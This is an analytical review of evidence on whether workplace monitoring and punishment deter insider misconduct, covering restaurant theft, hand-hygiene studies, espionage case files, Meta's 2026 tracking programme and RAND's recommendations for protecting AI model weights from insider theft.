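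Hand-washing compliance rose strongly when monitoring began but later declined. KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018) reports that after three years, use of the hand-washing dispensers had fallen back to its level in the first month of the project. The researchers calculated that at this rate, the benefit would take ten years to disappear completely.

Some units stopped monitoring individuals but kept recording how often people used the dispensers, so Staats and colleagues could still measure hand hygiene in the same way. Compliance in these units fell below its level before monitoring began. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that monitoring needs sustained commitment from managers.

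This is the clearest evidence that monitoring can leave people less inclined to follow a rule than they were at the start, though there are other explanations. Staff may have taken the end of a well-known programme as a sign that managers no longer cared about hand hygiene. Or managers may have ended the programme in units where they had already lost interest in hand hygiene, and compliance might have fallen anyway. In neither case would monitoring have weakened anyone's conscience, but in either case an organisation that stops monitoring may end up with lower compliance than it had before monitoring began.

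Skipping hand-washing is a convenience violation that saves a busy nurse only a few seconds. The hand-washing evidence also fits poorly with the broader claim that monitoring provokes misconduct, because compliance was better than before while the monitoring lasted, and the harm came from withdrawing it.

### Average effects across studies

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. It covers 70 independent samples from 63 studies and expresses each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two things are unrelated. Counterproductive work behaviour is voluntary behaviour that violates an organisation's norms, from working slowly to humiliating colleagues.

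| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive work behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These correlations are small. If 100 of 200 employees were monitored, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that about 55 of the monitored employees and 45 of the others showed more counterproductive behaviour than the median. Siegel and colleagues point out that even small effects on stress and satisfaction can add up for someone who works under monitoring for years.

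The true correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour also varies a lot between studies. Siegel and colleagues estimate its standard deviation at 0.16. If the true correlations follow a bell curve around the average of 0.09, monitoring would be associated with *less* counterproductive behaviour in nearly 30% of settings. One of the more precise samples showed a strong relationship in that direction.

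The choice of studies in the pool matters even more. All the studies of counterproductive behaviour relied on reports by employees or their co-workers, so the pool contains nothing like the restaurant study, which measured theft from sales records. Only one of them took place in a laboratory. Nearly all the field studies in the meta-analysis compared people or workplaces that already differed in monitoring, so most of this evidence is also open to the objection that employers monitor where they have problems. The pool includes Thiel and colleagues' research, so the meta-analysis doesn't independently confirm that research. Siegel and colleagues left out the hand hygiene studies because they considered hand hygiene a single, well-defined behaviour. That choice is reasonable in a study of work behaviour in general, but stealing from a till and copying a forbidden file are also single, well-defined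 behaviours.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that organisations which monitor more transparently and less invasively can expect more positive attitudes from staff. König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, reviewed several strands of research and found much the same averages as the 2022 meta-analysis: no overall effect on performance, slightly more strain and slightly worse attitudes to the job. He suggests that the averages may be small because monitoring has opposing effects that partly cancel out. If so, an average near zero is a poor guide to how a particular system will affect a particular workforce.

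### Reducing the motive

If grievance drives misconduct, an employer might do better to remove the grievance. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has a long-running programme on insider threats, have proposed using positive incentives to do this. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) call monitoring, restrictions and punishment "negative incentives" because they force staff to act in the organisation's interests, whereas positive incentives make staff want to do so. In *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction*, Moore argues that relying too heavily on negative incentives can make insider threats worse. He argues that positive incentives can complement negative ones, and does not propose abandoning monitoring.

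Positive deterrence mainly aims to increase *perceived organisational support*, the extent to which employees believe their organisation values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence* lists practices that should help, including flexible work, fair pay, help for employees with personal problems, and constructive supervision. These practices should reduce disgruntlement, a common motive for sabotage, theft and espionage by insiders. The name "positive deterrence" is a little misleading, because employees who refrain from theft out of loyalty are not responding to a threat of punishment.

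The evidence that monitoring provokes misconduct is thin. *Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threat* (2016) bases its model on three insider incidents and a survey of organisations, and presents the work as a first step. Case studies of disgruntled insiders can show how a grievance developed into an offence, but they leave out the people who had similar grievances and did nothing.

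Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are disgruntled. Over some period, five employees steal from it, four of them disgruntled. A disgruntled employee is then 36 times as likely to steal as any other employee, but 996 of the 1,000 don't steal, so disgruntlement is nearly useless for picking out thieves. The appeal of the proposal is that the company would not have to identify anyone in advance. If better management halved the number of disgruntled employees, the expected number of thieves would fall from five to about three, assuming the rate of theft in each group stayed the same.

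That calculation assumes that disgruntlement causes theft. If the four thieves were people who resent every employer, better management would not have stopped them. It would also do little about an insider who steals for money or under threat. But supporting staff has benefits of its own and avoids the risk that monitoring creates the grievance, so an employer could reasonably try it on weaker evidence than an intrusive control would require.

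### The protest at Meta

Meta's experience in 2026 shows how staff at an AI developer reacted to very detailed recording. In April the company told employees about its Model Capability Initiative, which logged keystrokes, mouse movements, clicks and menu navigation on work computers to produce training data for AI agents that use computers the way people do. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports that Meta said it would not use the data for anything else. The programme was not meant to deter misconduct, so it cannot show whether monitoring deters it.

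At first, employees could not opt out. More than 1,800 eventually signed a petition against the programme, according to Mathur (2026), in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to build systems to replace them. In May, during the protest, Meta laid off 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. It later let staff pause the data collection for up to 30 minutes and ask for an exemption.

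Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. On 22 June, Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company* that Meta was pausing the programme. Meta said it had no indication that anyone had accessed the data improperly, according to Eastern Eye's *Meta pauses AI tracking programme after employee backlash over workplace surveillance*. Two months later the programme was still suspended, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned.

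None of these reports describes employees stealing, sabotaging systems or breaking security rules in response. The employees protested openly and lawfully, and they largely won. It is also unclear how much of their anger was about being recorded. Meta already had access to activity on company devices under its standard policies, and the petition was about the new collection of data for AI training. Employees who had just seen colleagues lose their jobs had an obvious reason to object to training their possible replacements.

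A full record of what employees type will include passwords and confidential conversations, so the record is itself worth stealing. A company that records everything to protect one secret therefore creates a second store of sensitive material that it must also protect from insiders.

### Worse attitudes and less theft

Defenders of monitoring can accept most of this evidence, because a system can make many employees slightly less happy and still stop a few of them from stealing. Staff surveys will detect the unhappiness but miss most of the theft. In the restaurants that used monitoring software, flagged theft fell and servers with no record of theft became less likely to leave, which suggests that any resentment they felt was not strong enough to make them quit.

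Worse attitudes also seem to be a weak cause of misconduct. In the correlations Siegel and colleagues took from a large research database, counterproductive behaviour correlated at −0.19 with job satisfaction and 0.27 with stress. If monitoring affected behaviour only by lowering satisfaction, its expected correlation with counterproductive behaviour would be 0.10 × 0.19, or about 0.02. If it acted only through stress, the correlation would be about 0.03. Together, these would account for little more than half of the 0.09 in the meta-analysis. The rest could come from a loss of felt responsibility, as Thiel and colleagues would expect, or from employers' tendency to monitor where misconduct is already common.

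The defenders also argue that researchers call very different practices monitoring. The restaurant software searched existing sales records for a few kinds of theft, while Meta's programme recorded nearly everything people did on their computers. Staff may well accept the narrower kind more readily, especially if it protects something that plainly belongs to the company and applies equally to everyone with access. Thiel and colleagues recommend explaining what the employer collects and why, giving staff a say in where monitoring should stop, and then keeping to those limits. They cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring increased employees' acceptance of it by about 70%.

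However, employees who accept monitoring won't necessarily behave more honestly. None of these studies compared theft under narrow, well-explained monitoring with theft under blanket tracking. Siegel and colleagues examined whether telling staff the purpose of monitoring affected their satisfaction and stress, but had too few studies to reach a conclusion.

Their results also show that monitoring was more strongly associated with lower job satisfaction and higher stress when it gave employees feedback. Its correlation with job satisfaction was −0.31 with feedback and −0.10 without, and its correlation with stress was 0.27 with feedback and −0.02 without. These figures come from only a handful of samples, and most of the feedback was probably about performance. But the callers at the fundraising company stayed more honest when they kept seeing the results of checks, so regular reminders may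 be both what makes monitoring deter misconduct and what staff like least about it.

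## The case that determined insiders are not deterred

Many security engineers and counter-intelligence researchers think that restaurant servers and resentful office staff are a poor guide to the insider an employer should fear most. They argue that someone prepared to copy a company's most valuable secret has already accepted the risk of punishment or expects to escape it. A recording of that person at work will show investigators how the theft happened, but only after the secret is gone. Denying the person access would have prevented the theft, so on this view an employer should remove access wherever it can rather than rely on staff being afraid to misuse it.

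In Becker's terms, monitoring changes only p, the chance of punishment. A large payment or commitment to a cause raises G, the gain from misconduct, and a planned departure or a refuge abroad reduces L, the loss from punishment. Some people are also so sure of themselves that they would estimate p as near zero whatever monitoring their employer installed.

Most of the evidence comes from two sets of case files. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), written for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, covers 209 people who spied, tried to spy or committed related offences such as leaking secrets. Courts convicted most of them, but the total also includes people who fled or died before trial. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011), from CERT, the security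 programme of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, covers 48 thefts of confidential business information that led to prosecutions in the United States.

### Money

Herbig's coders judged each person's strongest motive from published sources. The table groups people by when they began.

| Strongest motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
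| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

Money was the strongest motive for almost half of them, but few earned much. The four who became millionaires all began before 1990. Of those who began later, 68% received nothing. Across all three periods, about half of those who went unpaid did so because the authorities intercepted them before they could deliver anything.

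James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, wrote 30 papers for a Chinese contact between 1997 and 2008. Prosecutors described them as thinly disguised versions of classified military reports. He was paid $800 to $1,500 for each paper, or at most $45,000 in total. If he valued his career and liberty at $2 million (an invented figure), the money was worth the risk only if he thought the chance of punishment was below about 2%. He may never have made such a calculation, or even admitted to himself what he was doing.

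The files contain little evidence that huge payments make people impossible to deter, because hardly anyone received one. They do show people risking prison for small sums, which is also discouraging for an employer that relies on the threat of punishment.

Mint reports that a former Twitter employee, Ahmad Abouammo, took hundreds of thousands of dollars to pass Saudi Arabia private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom, and received a 42-month sentence. A foreign government would presumably pay far more for an AI model that was expensive to train. A payment of several million dollars could exceed everything an employee stands to lose.

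### Loyalty, pressure and refuge abroad

Herbig defines divided loyalties as a commitment to another country or cause that a person puts before the United States. It was the strongest motive for 35% of the people who began offending in 1990 or later, up from 18% in the 1980s. Part of the rise is due to the recent group including more kinds of offence, such as leaks and breaches of export controls. But 24 people across the whole period acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek payment. Someone like this may accept prison as a consequence of doing the right thing. A leaker who hopes to be recognised as a whistleblower may even plan to be identified, in which case better records of who opened a file would not deter them.

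The business thefts show a similar pattern. Moore and colleagues found that 12 of the 48 thieves meant to benefit a foreign government or company, and concluded that loyalty to their native country had outweighed loyalty to their employer.

Coercion appears much less often in the case files than in security training. Mint reports that OpenAI has warned staff about outsiders who offer money or sex, and quotes a security consultant who thinks that spies also look for personal secrets to use as blackmail. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) describes employees whose authoritarian home countries pressure them into spying. Herbig found that coercion was a motive in eleven cases and the strongest motive in only five, all of which began before 1980. The true share could be lower, because spies have good reason to claim blackmail after an arrest, or higher, because people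 who report a threat to their employer never become cases.

A foreign state could also protect a thief from punishment. This rarely worked for Herbig's spies. Eight of the 209 defected before prosecution, none of whom began spying after 1989, and only 4% of the most recent group received no prison sentence. Thieves of business information may have better prospects. Some in the CERT files hoped to settle in the country they were helping. One asked her supervisor for a project that would give her more access to sensitive information, and weeks later went abroad with a company laptop and many documents. Since CERT included only people whom US prosecutors took to court, the files are likely to omit those who got away.

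### Confidence and a sense of ownership

A hidden FBI camera recorded Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, in a rental car with Tai Shen Kuo, who was collecting information for China but had told Bergersen it would go to Taiwan. Bergersen had a report with him and said he would go to jail if anyone found out he had shared it. Kuo assured him that he would only take notes. Bergersen then waited in the car while Kuo sat in a restaurant and copied out large sections. Bergersen already knew how serious the punishment would be, so Kuo only had to persuade him that it was unlikely.

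Such confidence can be justified for years. The FBI learned of Kuo only because it found his name in an address book while searching another suspect's home. It looked into Fondren, who had been writing his papers for more than a decade, only because it arrested Kuo at Fondren's house. John Walker, a Navy radioman, spied for 20 years. Herbig also reports that three-quarters of the people who began spying after 1989 managed to pass on information, and an insider who passes on a complete copy of a model needs to succeed only once.

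Other thieves were unconcerned because they did not think they were stealing. Moore and colleagues classed 27 of the 48 people in the CERT study as "Entitled Independents", who acted mostly alone and took information to a new job or a side business. About three-quarters of them took material from their own area of work, 37% had helped to develop what they took, and 41% had signed an agreement that covered the employer's intellectual property. Only 22% took steps to deceive the employer. One of them stole and sold a copy of his employer's software, then wrote a long manuscript declaring his innocence and accusing everyone at the trial of lying.

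Moore and colleagues thought that people with this sense of entitlement tend to overestimate their own abilities and underestimate other people's. Their evidence for the feeling is indirect. Where they had no interviews, they inferred entitlement partly from whether the person had worked on the material. Many honest engineers have also worked on their employers' products, and some of them probably feel entitled to a copy.

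### Thieves who were leaving anyway

In the CERT files, 56% of the thieves stole something within a month of resigning, when they had little to fear from dismissal. According to Infosecurity Magazine, another report found that about 65% of insiders who stole intellectual property had already accepted a job with a competitor or started their own company. Some of that report's other figures closely match CERT's, so it may draw on the same cases.

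In *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) tried to work out how far back an employer should check a departing employee's records. Of the 93 thefts they started with, only 26 had precise enough dates and the right order of events. For each of these, they counted the days between the last known theft and the thief's departure, then fitted a curve to the intervals and used it to simulate 1,000 sets of data. On average, about 70% of last thefts in the simulated data fell in the final 60 days of employment, and slightly more than 30% in the final three weeks.

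The estimate is rough. A statistical test showed that the real intervals differed from the fitted curve, and the researchers accepted that the curve could be wrong. They also excluded every case in which the employer discovered the theft before the thief left, which probably makes theft look more concentrated around departures than it is.

Employees who steal in their last weeks may do so because they no longer fear dismissal or because the information has just become useful to them. The dates of the thefts are not enough to tell which. More than a third of the Entitled Independents had no specific plan for what they took, and took it while they still could in case they ever needed it.

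### Removing access

If motives are this varied and this hard to change, it makes sense to prefer controls that work regardless of motive. In 2024, RAND told AI developers to make several such controls urgent priorities: gathering all copies of the model weights onto a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and redesigning the software the remaining people use.

A researcher testing or adjusting a model needs the system to run calculations on the model's weights, but rarely needs to open the whole file. RAND therefore recommended interfaces that allow approved operations and make copying difficult. It also recommended that sensitive operations require approval from more than one person. For stronger protection later, it suggested special hardware that would hold the weights and release only the model's output, along with physical limits on how fast data can leave.

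Limiting how fast data can leave a secured system is effective because the files are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the system's only outbound connection carries 100 kilobytes a second. A complete copy would take about 231 days, even if the thief used the entire connection, and no payment or threat could speed it up. But the same connection has to carry the model's answers to legitimate users, and a popular commercial service would need far more than 100 kilobytes a second.

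Fewer people with access should mean fewer attempts at theft. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 500 people can copy the weights and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year. The expected number of attempts is 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. If monitoring cut attempts by a fifth, roughly the reduction in flagged theft at the restaurants, the expected number would fall to 0.04 a year. If the company instead removed access from 450 of the 500 people, it would fall to 0.005. This assumes that everyone is equally likely to steal and that a foreign intelligence service would not concentrate its efforts on the 50 who still have access.

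RAND's security level for stopping insiders includes monitoring as well as access limits, because RAND thought defenders should assume that an attacker will have access or abilities they did not expect. Its recommendations rest mainly on the judgement of 32 experts, only two of whom RAND listed as specialists in insider threats, and not on any comparison of thefts with and without these controls.

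The CERT cases offer some evidence about the effect of dividing up access. In the other 21 cases, which Moore and colleagues called "Ambitious Leader" cases, someone recruited insiders or guided them to steal for a larger purpose. In just over half of these, the lead insider had permission to use only part of the material and had to get the rest, mainly by recruiting colleagues. Divided access did not stop these thefts, but it forced the leaders to plan more and involve more people. All 21 cases left warning signs that the employer could have noticed.

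Limiting access works less well for knowledge. The former Google engineer convicted in January 2026 took thousands of pages of documents, according to Mint, so locking away model weights would not have stopped him. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), recommends dividing research into compartments so that fewer people know the whole of a valuable technique. The experts consulted for the report rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Protection against the most capable states might require government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Even then, a company cannot make the inventor of a technique forget it, so it still depends on that person choosing not to share it.

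### People who never became cases

Everyone in these files committed or attempted an offence, so the files cannot show how many other people considered one and decided against it.

Two hypothetical companies have the same monitoring. At the first, 20 employees are tempted to steal a secret, and all 20 do. At the second, 200 are tempted, but the monitoring deters 180 of them. Investigators at each company would have 20 files on employees who stole despite the monitoring. The files could look identical, although monitoring prevented no thefts at the first company and 90% of them at the second.

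The thieves' lack of concern also doesn't show whether monitoring deters people. If monitoring deters everyone who worries about getting caught, the people who still steal will be the ones who don't worry. One would therefore expect thieves to be confident whether monitoring had deterred most people or nobody. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2011 study, writing that they do not know how many people such concerns may deter.

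The files are also weak evidence about monitoring because many of the offenders may have been subject to little of it. Walker began spying in the 1960s, long before employers recorded computer sessions. CERT's summary of the 48 cases covers signed agreements, planning and deception, but not whether the thieves knew about any monitoring. The agreements did not stop the people who signed them, but signing an agreement is closer to being reminded of the rule than to facing a higher chance of punishment.

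Not all of the thieves in the CERT cases were determined insiders. Only a third of the Entitled Independents planned the theft more than a month before they left, so much of the CERT evidence concerns opportunistic theft by people who had access, a new job and a vague sense that the work was theirs. A clear warning in the week they resigned and a credible promise to check their downloads might have deterred some of them.

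The same problem affects the evidence on access limits, because a collection of successful thefts also leaves out would-be thieves whom the system stopped from copying a file. The case for technical barriers is stronger mainly because an engineer can test a barrier by asking a colleague to try to get past it, while nobody can test a determined insider's state of mind that way.

### What monitoring might still change

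A determined thief may still change the plan to avoid attention, which can reduce the damage. Bergersen's fear of jail did not stop him from sharing the report, but it may explain why Kuo copied sections by hand instead of keeping the document. Notes on a written report may be nearly as useful as the original. But nobody can copy terabytes of model weights by hand, and a thief who takes only some of them probably can't run the model. Fear of making large transfers therefore protects weights better than it protects ideas.

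Caution also slows people down, which gives the employer longer to notice. But Moore and colleagues, citing psychological research on sunk costs, suggest that people who have spent time planning a theft become less likely to abandon it. So an employee who spends months finding a way past the monitoring may be more committed at the end than at the start.

Monitoring's most promising effect may be on accomplices. A determined leader may need help from people who can be deterred. Suppose a theft requires three recruits, and monitoring gives each a 30% chance of refusing out of fear. The chance that all three agree is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Any of the three might also report the approach. Requiring several people to approve access makes this effect larger, because a thief then has to persuade more people.

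Known monitoring could also help an employee who is being blackmailed. Saying "they record everything I do" gives the employee a believable reason for refusing that doesn't depend on courage. A blackmailer who believes it might target someone else, or might demand something the employer doesn't record.

These effects are plausible, but the case files do not measure them. CERT's evidence points to a possible drawback. In the Ambitious Leader cases, thieves who had signed an agreement usually also deceived their employers. Moore and colleagues suggest that publicising a company's concern about theft may lead thieves to hide their actions more often, although the deception gives the company another chance to detect them.

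### Government staff with security clearances

Better evidence could come from the US government, which monitors many people whose secrets foreign states would pay for. Executive Order 13587, which President Obama signed in 2011, required agencies with classified computer networks to set up insider-threat programmes, and monitoring users' activity became a standard part of them.

Herbig's data cannot show whether this deterred anyone. They end in 2015, and her most recent group combines people who began offending before the order with those who began after it. Also, only 67 known offenders began from 1990 through 2015, or about 13 every five years. If monitoring had reduced that by a quarter, to about 10, the difference would be well within chance variation.

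Recent figures understate how many people have begun spying, because detection can take years. Some of the people whom PERSEREC added to its database after 2008 had begun much earlier, so a count of those who began in the last few years will always be incomplete. As with any count of detected cases, better monitoring could also deter some spying without lowering the count, because it would catch a larger share of the spying that remains.

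An agency could learn more by measuring snooping, which is more common than espionage. It could plant decoy files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, announce new monitoring in some offices several months before others, and compare how often staff in each group open them. Most people who opened a decoy would be curious rather than spies, so a lower rate in the offices told first would show that monitoring deters snooping. The result would apply to determined insiders only if some of them begin by looking around and go no further when they think someone will notice.

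## Whether certainty or severity of punishment matters more

An employer can make staff fear punishment more by catching more rule-breakers or by punishing them more harshly. In Becker's formula, the two are interchangeable for an offender who is indifferent to risk. Criminologists have found that offenders respond more to the chance of detection than to the severity of punishment. In workplaces both seem to matter, but researchers disagree about which matters more. Most of them rely on surveys, which make it hard to tell whether fear of punishment affects conduct or the reverse.

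### Prison sentences and police officers

In a 2013 review for economists, Nagin concluded that lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest deterrent effect. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment.

In a later summary, Nagin picked out five studies of the threat of prison that he found convincing. In Richmond, Virginia, authorities began sending people with a felony record who committed gun crimes to federal court, where they faced far longer sentences. This had no apparent effect on gun homicides. In Florida, offending barely changed when young people turned 18 and became subject to the harsher adult courts. In a national survey, young men's estimates of the risk of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points at the age of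 majority, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

California's "three strikes" law did deter some crime. People with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of people who had one such conviction and were tried for a second but convicted of a lesser offence. Even so, imprisoning people for that long probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

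The largest effect came from the threat of the smallest punishment, a short spell in jail, which gave people in a randomised trial a powerful incentive to pay their overdue court-ordered fines. Nagin points out that jail was almost certain for those who still refused to pay, but also that the threat worked because jail is unpleasant.

Nagin's main evidence about certainty comes from sudden changes in policing that were unrelated to the crime rate. When terror alerts in Washington brought more police to the area around the National Mall, crime there fell. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Insider theft is more like fraud than robbery in that it rarely happens where a patrol could see it.

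Nagin concluded that this research supports a narrower claim than the usual one about certainty, because the evidence is almost exclusively about the chance that the police catch an offender. It cannot show whether mandatory prison for those already caught would deter anyone. For an employer, it gives some support to reviewing more sessions, but none to automatically dismissing every offender.

Nagin also distinguishes police who catch offenders after a crime from "sentinels", police whose presence discourages people from attempting a crime. He thinks most deterrence by police comes from sentinels. Studies found that responding faster to emergency calls did not lead to more arrests, and he doubts that better investigation would raise the risk of arrest much.

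A recording that someone reviews weeks later is closer to an investigation than to a patrol. The closest workplace equivalent to a patrol may be a security team that contacts a user within minutes of an unusual transfer. But recordings have an advantage over most criminal investigations because they show which account the offender used.

### Why harsher punishment may add little

Part of the reason is that people care less about losses further in the future. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each year of prison 20% less weight than the one before. A sentence of L years then feels as bad as (1 − 0.8^L) / 0.2 years served immediately, so ten years feel like about 4.5 and twenty years like about 4.9. Doubling the sentence from ten years to twenty therefore adds only 11% to the threat, while doubling the chance of punishment would double it.

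To compare certainty and severity fairly, Durlauf and Nagin consider combinations with the same product, so the average sentence per offence stays constant. Four such combinations look very different to the offender at the same invented rate.

| Chance of punishment | Sentence | Average sentence per offence | Average loss as the offender feels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 1 year | 0.25 years |
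| 10% | 10 years | 1 year | 0.45 years |
| 50% | 2 years | 1 year | 0.90 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 1 year | 1.00 year |

This explanation depends on how impatient the offender is. For someone who discounts the future by only 3% a year, doubling a ten-year sentence adds about 74% to the threat. An engineer who spent years training for a career may have a discount rate closer to 3% than to 20%. If so, the weak effect of long sentences on street crime would be less reliable evidence of how engineers respond.

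Severity can also have diminishing returns, even for a patient person. An offender loses a job, a home and a reputation in the first months in prison, so a tenth year adds less to the punishment. Nagin reads the evidence as showing that crime falls steeply when some punishment replaces none, but hardly falls as punishment increases further. If so, an employer who ignores theft could gain a lot by starting to punish it, while one who already dismisses thieves would gain little by also promising to prosecute them.

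Another reason is that detection has costs of its own. Let d be the chance of detection, S the shame and lost standing that follow detection in any case, q the chance that formal punishment follows, and F the loss from that punishment. The expected loss is

d × (S + q × F)

Suppose an employee has a 10% chance of being detected (d). Detection would itself mean a loss worth $60,000 to the employee (S), with a 50% chance (q) of a formal punishment worth another $40,000 (F). The expected loss is $8,000. Doubling the chance of detection raises it to $16,000, but doubling the formal punishment raises it only to $10,000. In this example, certainty matters more even if the employee is patient and calculates the risk correctly.

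Paternoster and Iovanni (1986), in *The Deterrent Effect of Perceived Severity*, cite a survey that asked British youths what they would consider the most important consequence of an arrest. Trouble with family or friends was the most common answer, at 68%, while 22% chose the possibility of losing their job and only 10% chose the punishment.

For a professional, S could be very large, because colleagues and future employers may hear about a theft even if the case never reaches court. But it could be close to zero for someone who plans to move abroad and work for people who wanted the stolen material.

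### Theft at 47 firms

Clark and Hollinger also used their employee survey from 1979 and 1980 to compare certainty with severity. To measure perceived certainty, they asked employees how true it was that they would be caught if they took something from their employer. To measure perceived severity, they asked how managers would most commonly react to each kind of theft, with answers ranging from a reward to calling the police.

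They then divided employees into those who reported above-average theft and everyone else. The table shows the share who reported above-average theft, calculated from the study's counts for 8,957 employees.

| Expected chance of detection | Expected punishment | Aged 25 and under | Over 25 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Average or milder | 56% | 48% | 51% |
| Low | Harsher | 50% | 32% | 39% |
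| High | Average or milder | 33% | 19% | 24% |
| High | Harsher | 25% | 11% | 15% |

Employees who thought detection likely reported less theft, as did those who expected severe punishment, but the association was stronger for certainty of detection. Overall, 46% of employees who thought detection unlikely reported above-average theft, compared with 19% of those who thought it likely. The shares were 34% among employees who expected mild punishment and 21% among those who expected severe punishment. The odds of above-average theft (the number of people who reported it divided by the number who didn't) were about 3.5 times as high for employees who thought detection unlikely as for those who thought it likely, and about 1.9 times as high for those who expected mild rather than severe punishment.

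In Becker's formula, a harsher punishment should matter more to someone who expects detection, because the loss is multiplied by a larger probability. But Clark and Hollinger found that expecting a harsher punishment went with a similar proportional drop in the odds of theft whether or not the employee thought detection was likely.

Clark and Hollinger found that the results depended on age. From the top row of the table to the bottom, above-average theft falls by about three-quarters among older employees, but by little more than half among younger ones. Clark and Hollinger suggest that younger staff have less to lose because they tend to earn less, have fewer dependents and can more easily find a comparable job. Their friends at work may also be more tolerant of theft.

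That explanation fits Becker's model, but they did not measure what each employee stood to lose. At the fundraising company, the callers who expected difficulty finding another job cheated more when checks stopped. Young employees might also be harder to deter because they are more impulsive, and if so, raising their pay would not help much.

The severity result doesn't necessarily conflict with the studies of prison sentences, because the two cover different ranges of punishment. The prison studies mostly compared long sentences with longer ones, while Clark and Hollinger compared employees who expected managers to do little with employees who expected dismissal or the police. If added severity deters less as punishments get harsher, severity should matter more in Clark and Hollinger's data.

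### Misuse of computer systems

Researchers in information security have studied conduct closer to the theft of model weights. In *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009) asked 269 computer users at eight companies how certain and how severe they expected punishment for misuse to be, and how willing they would be to misuse a system themselves. Perceived severity was the stronger deterrent, the reverse of Clark and Hollinger's result. Both effects varied with people's moral standards.

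The disagreement may partly come from how certainty and severity are measured. In Becker's model, one can double either the certainty or the severity of punishment and compare the results, but questionnaire answers have no common unit. A one-point rise on a scale of likelihood isn't obviously a bigger or smaller change than a one-point rise on a scale of severity. The result also depends on how much people's answers vary. If nearly everyone at a company thinks detection is likely, differences in perceived certainty cannot explain much of the difference in their conduct, even if fear of detection keeps most of them honest.

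The kind of misconduct could also matter. Dismissal for taking a box of bandages would surprise many hospital workers, while someone who tampers with a computer system may expect to be detected and wonder mainly about the consequences. These two surveys don't show whether that is the reason.

Trang and Brendel (2019) combined the results of many such studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*. They found that sanctions reduced deviant behaviour overall, but that the effect depended on the setting. Deterrence theory predicted malicious conduct better than other violations. It also worked better in cultures where people more readily accept unequal power or are less comfortable with uncertainty.

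The stronger result for malicious conduct is encouraging for defenders of monitoring, who might have expected punishment to influence careless staff more than ill-intentioned ones. But studies in this literature count much ordinary misuse as "malicious". A survey is also unlikely to reach many people who are planning a serious theft, and those it does reach are unlikely to admit it.

Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) argue, more fundamentally, that information-security researchers have borrowed deterrence theory without examining its assumptions. One assumption is that people think about punishment before they act. An employee who copies a file to a faster machine to finish a job may not think about punishment at all, in which case neither its certainty nor its severity would affect the decision.

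### Whether fear changes conduct or conduct changes fear

Clark and Hollinger asked people about theft over the past year and about their expectations at the time of the survey. The expectations may therefore have resulted from the theft.

Suppose 1,000 employees all start the year believing that a thief would probably be caught. During the year, 200 of them steal for reasons unrelated to that belief. Managers catch 20, and the other 180 conclude that nobody checks. A year-end survey would find that all 180 employees who think detection unlikely have stolen, compared with 20 of the other 820, or about 2%. Thinking detection unlikely would be almost perfectly associated with theft, even though fear of detection had influenced nobody.

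Paternoster and Iovanni tested how much this matters by surveying students at nine high schools in a city in the American south-east in the autumn of 1981 and again a year later. They asked about petty theft, vandalism, under-age drinking and marijuana use, and had complete answers from 1,173 students. They could then compare the students' expectations in 1981 with what the students had done before and what they did over the following year.

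Past offending correlated at −0.31 with perceived certainty of punishment and −0.27 with perceived severity. For offending in the following year, the correlations were −0.27 and −0.19. Pupils who expected punishment did offend less later, but the usual kind of survey, which compares perceptions with past offending, would have overstated the relationship, particularly for severity.

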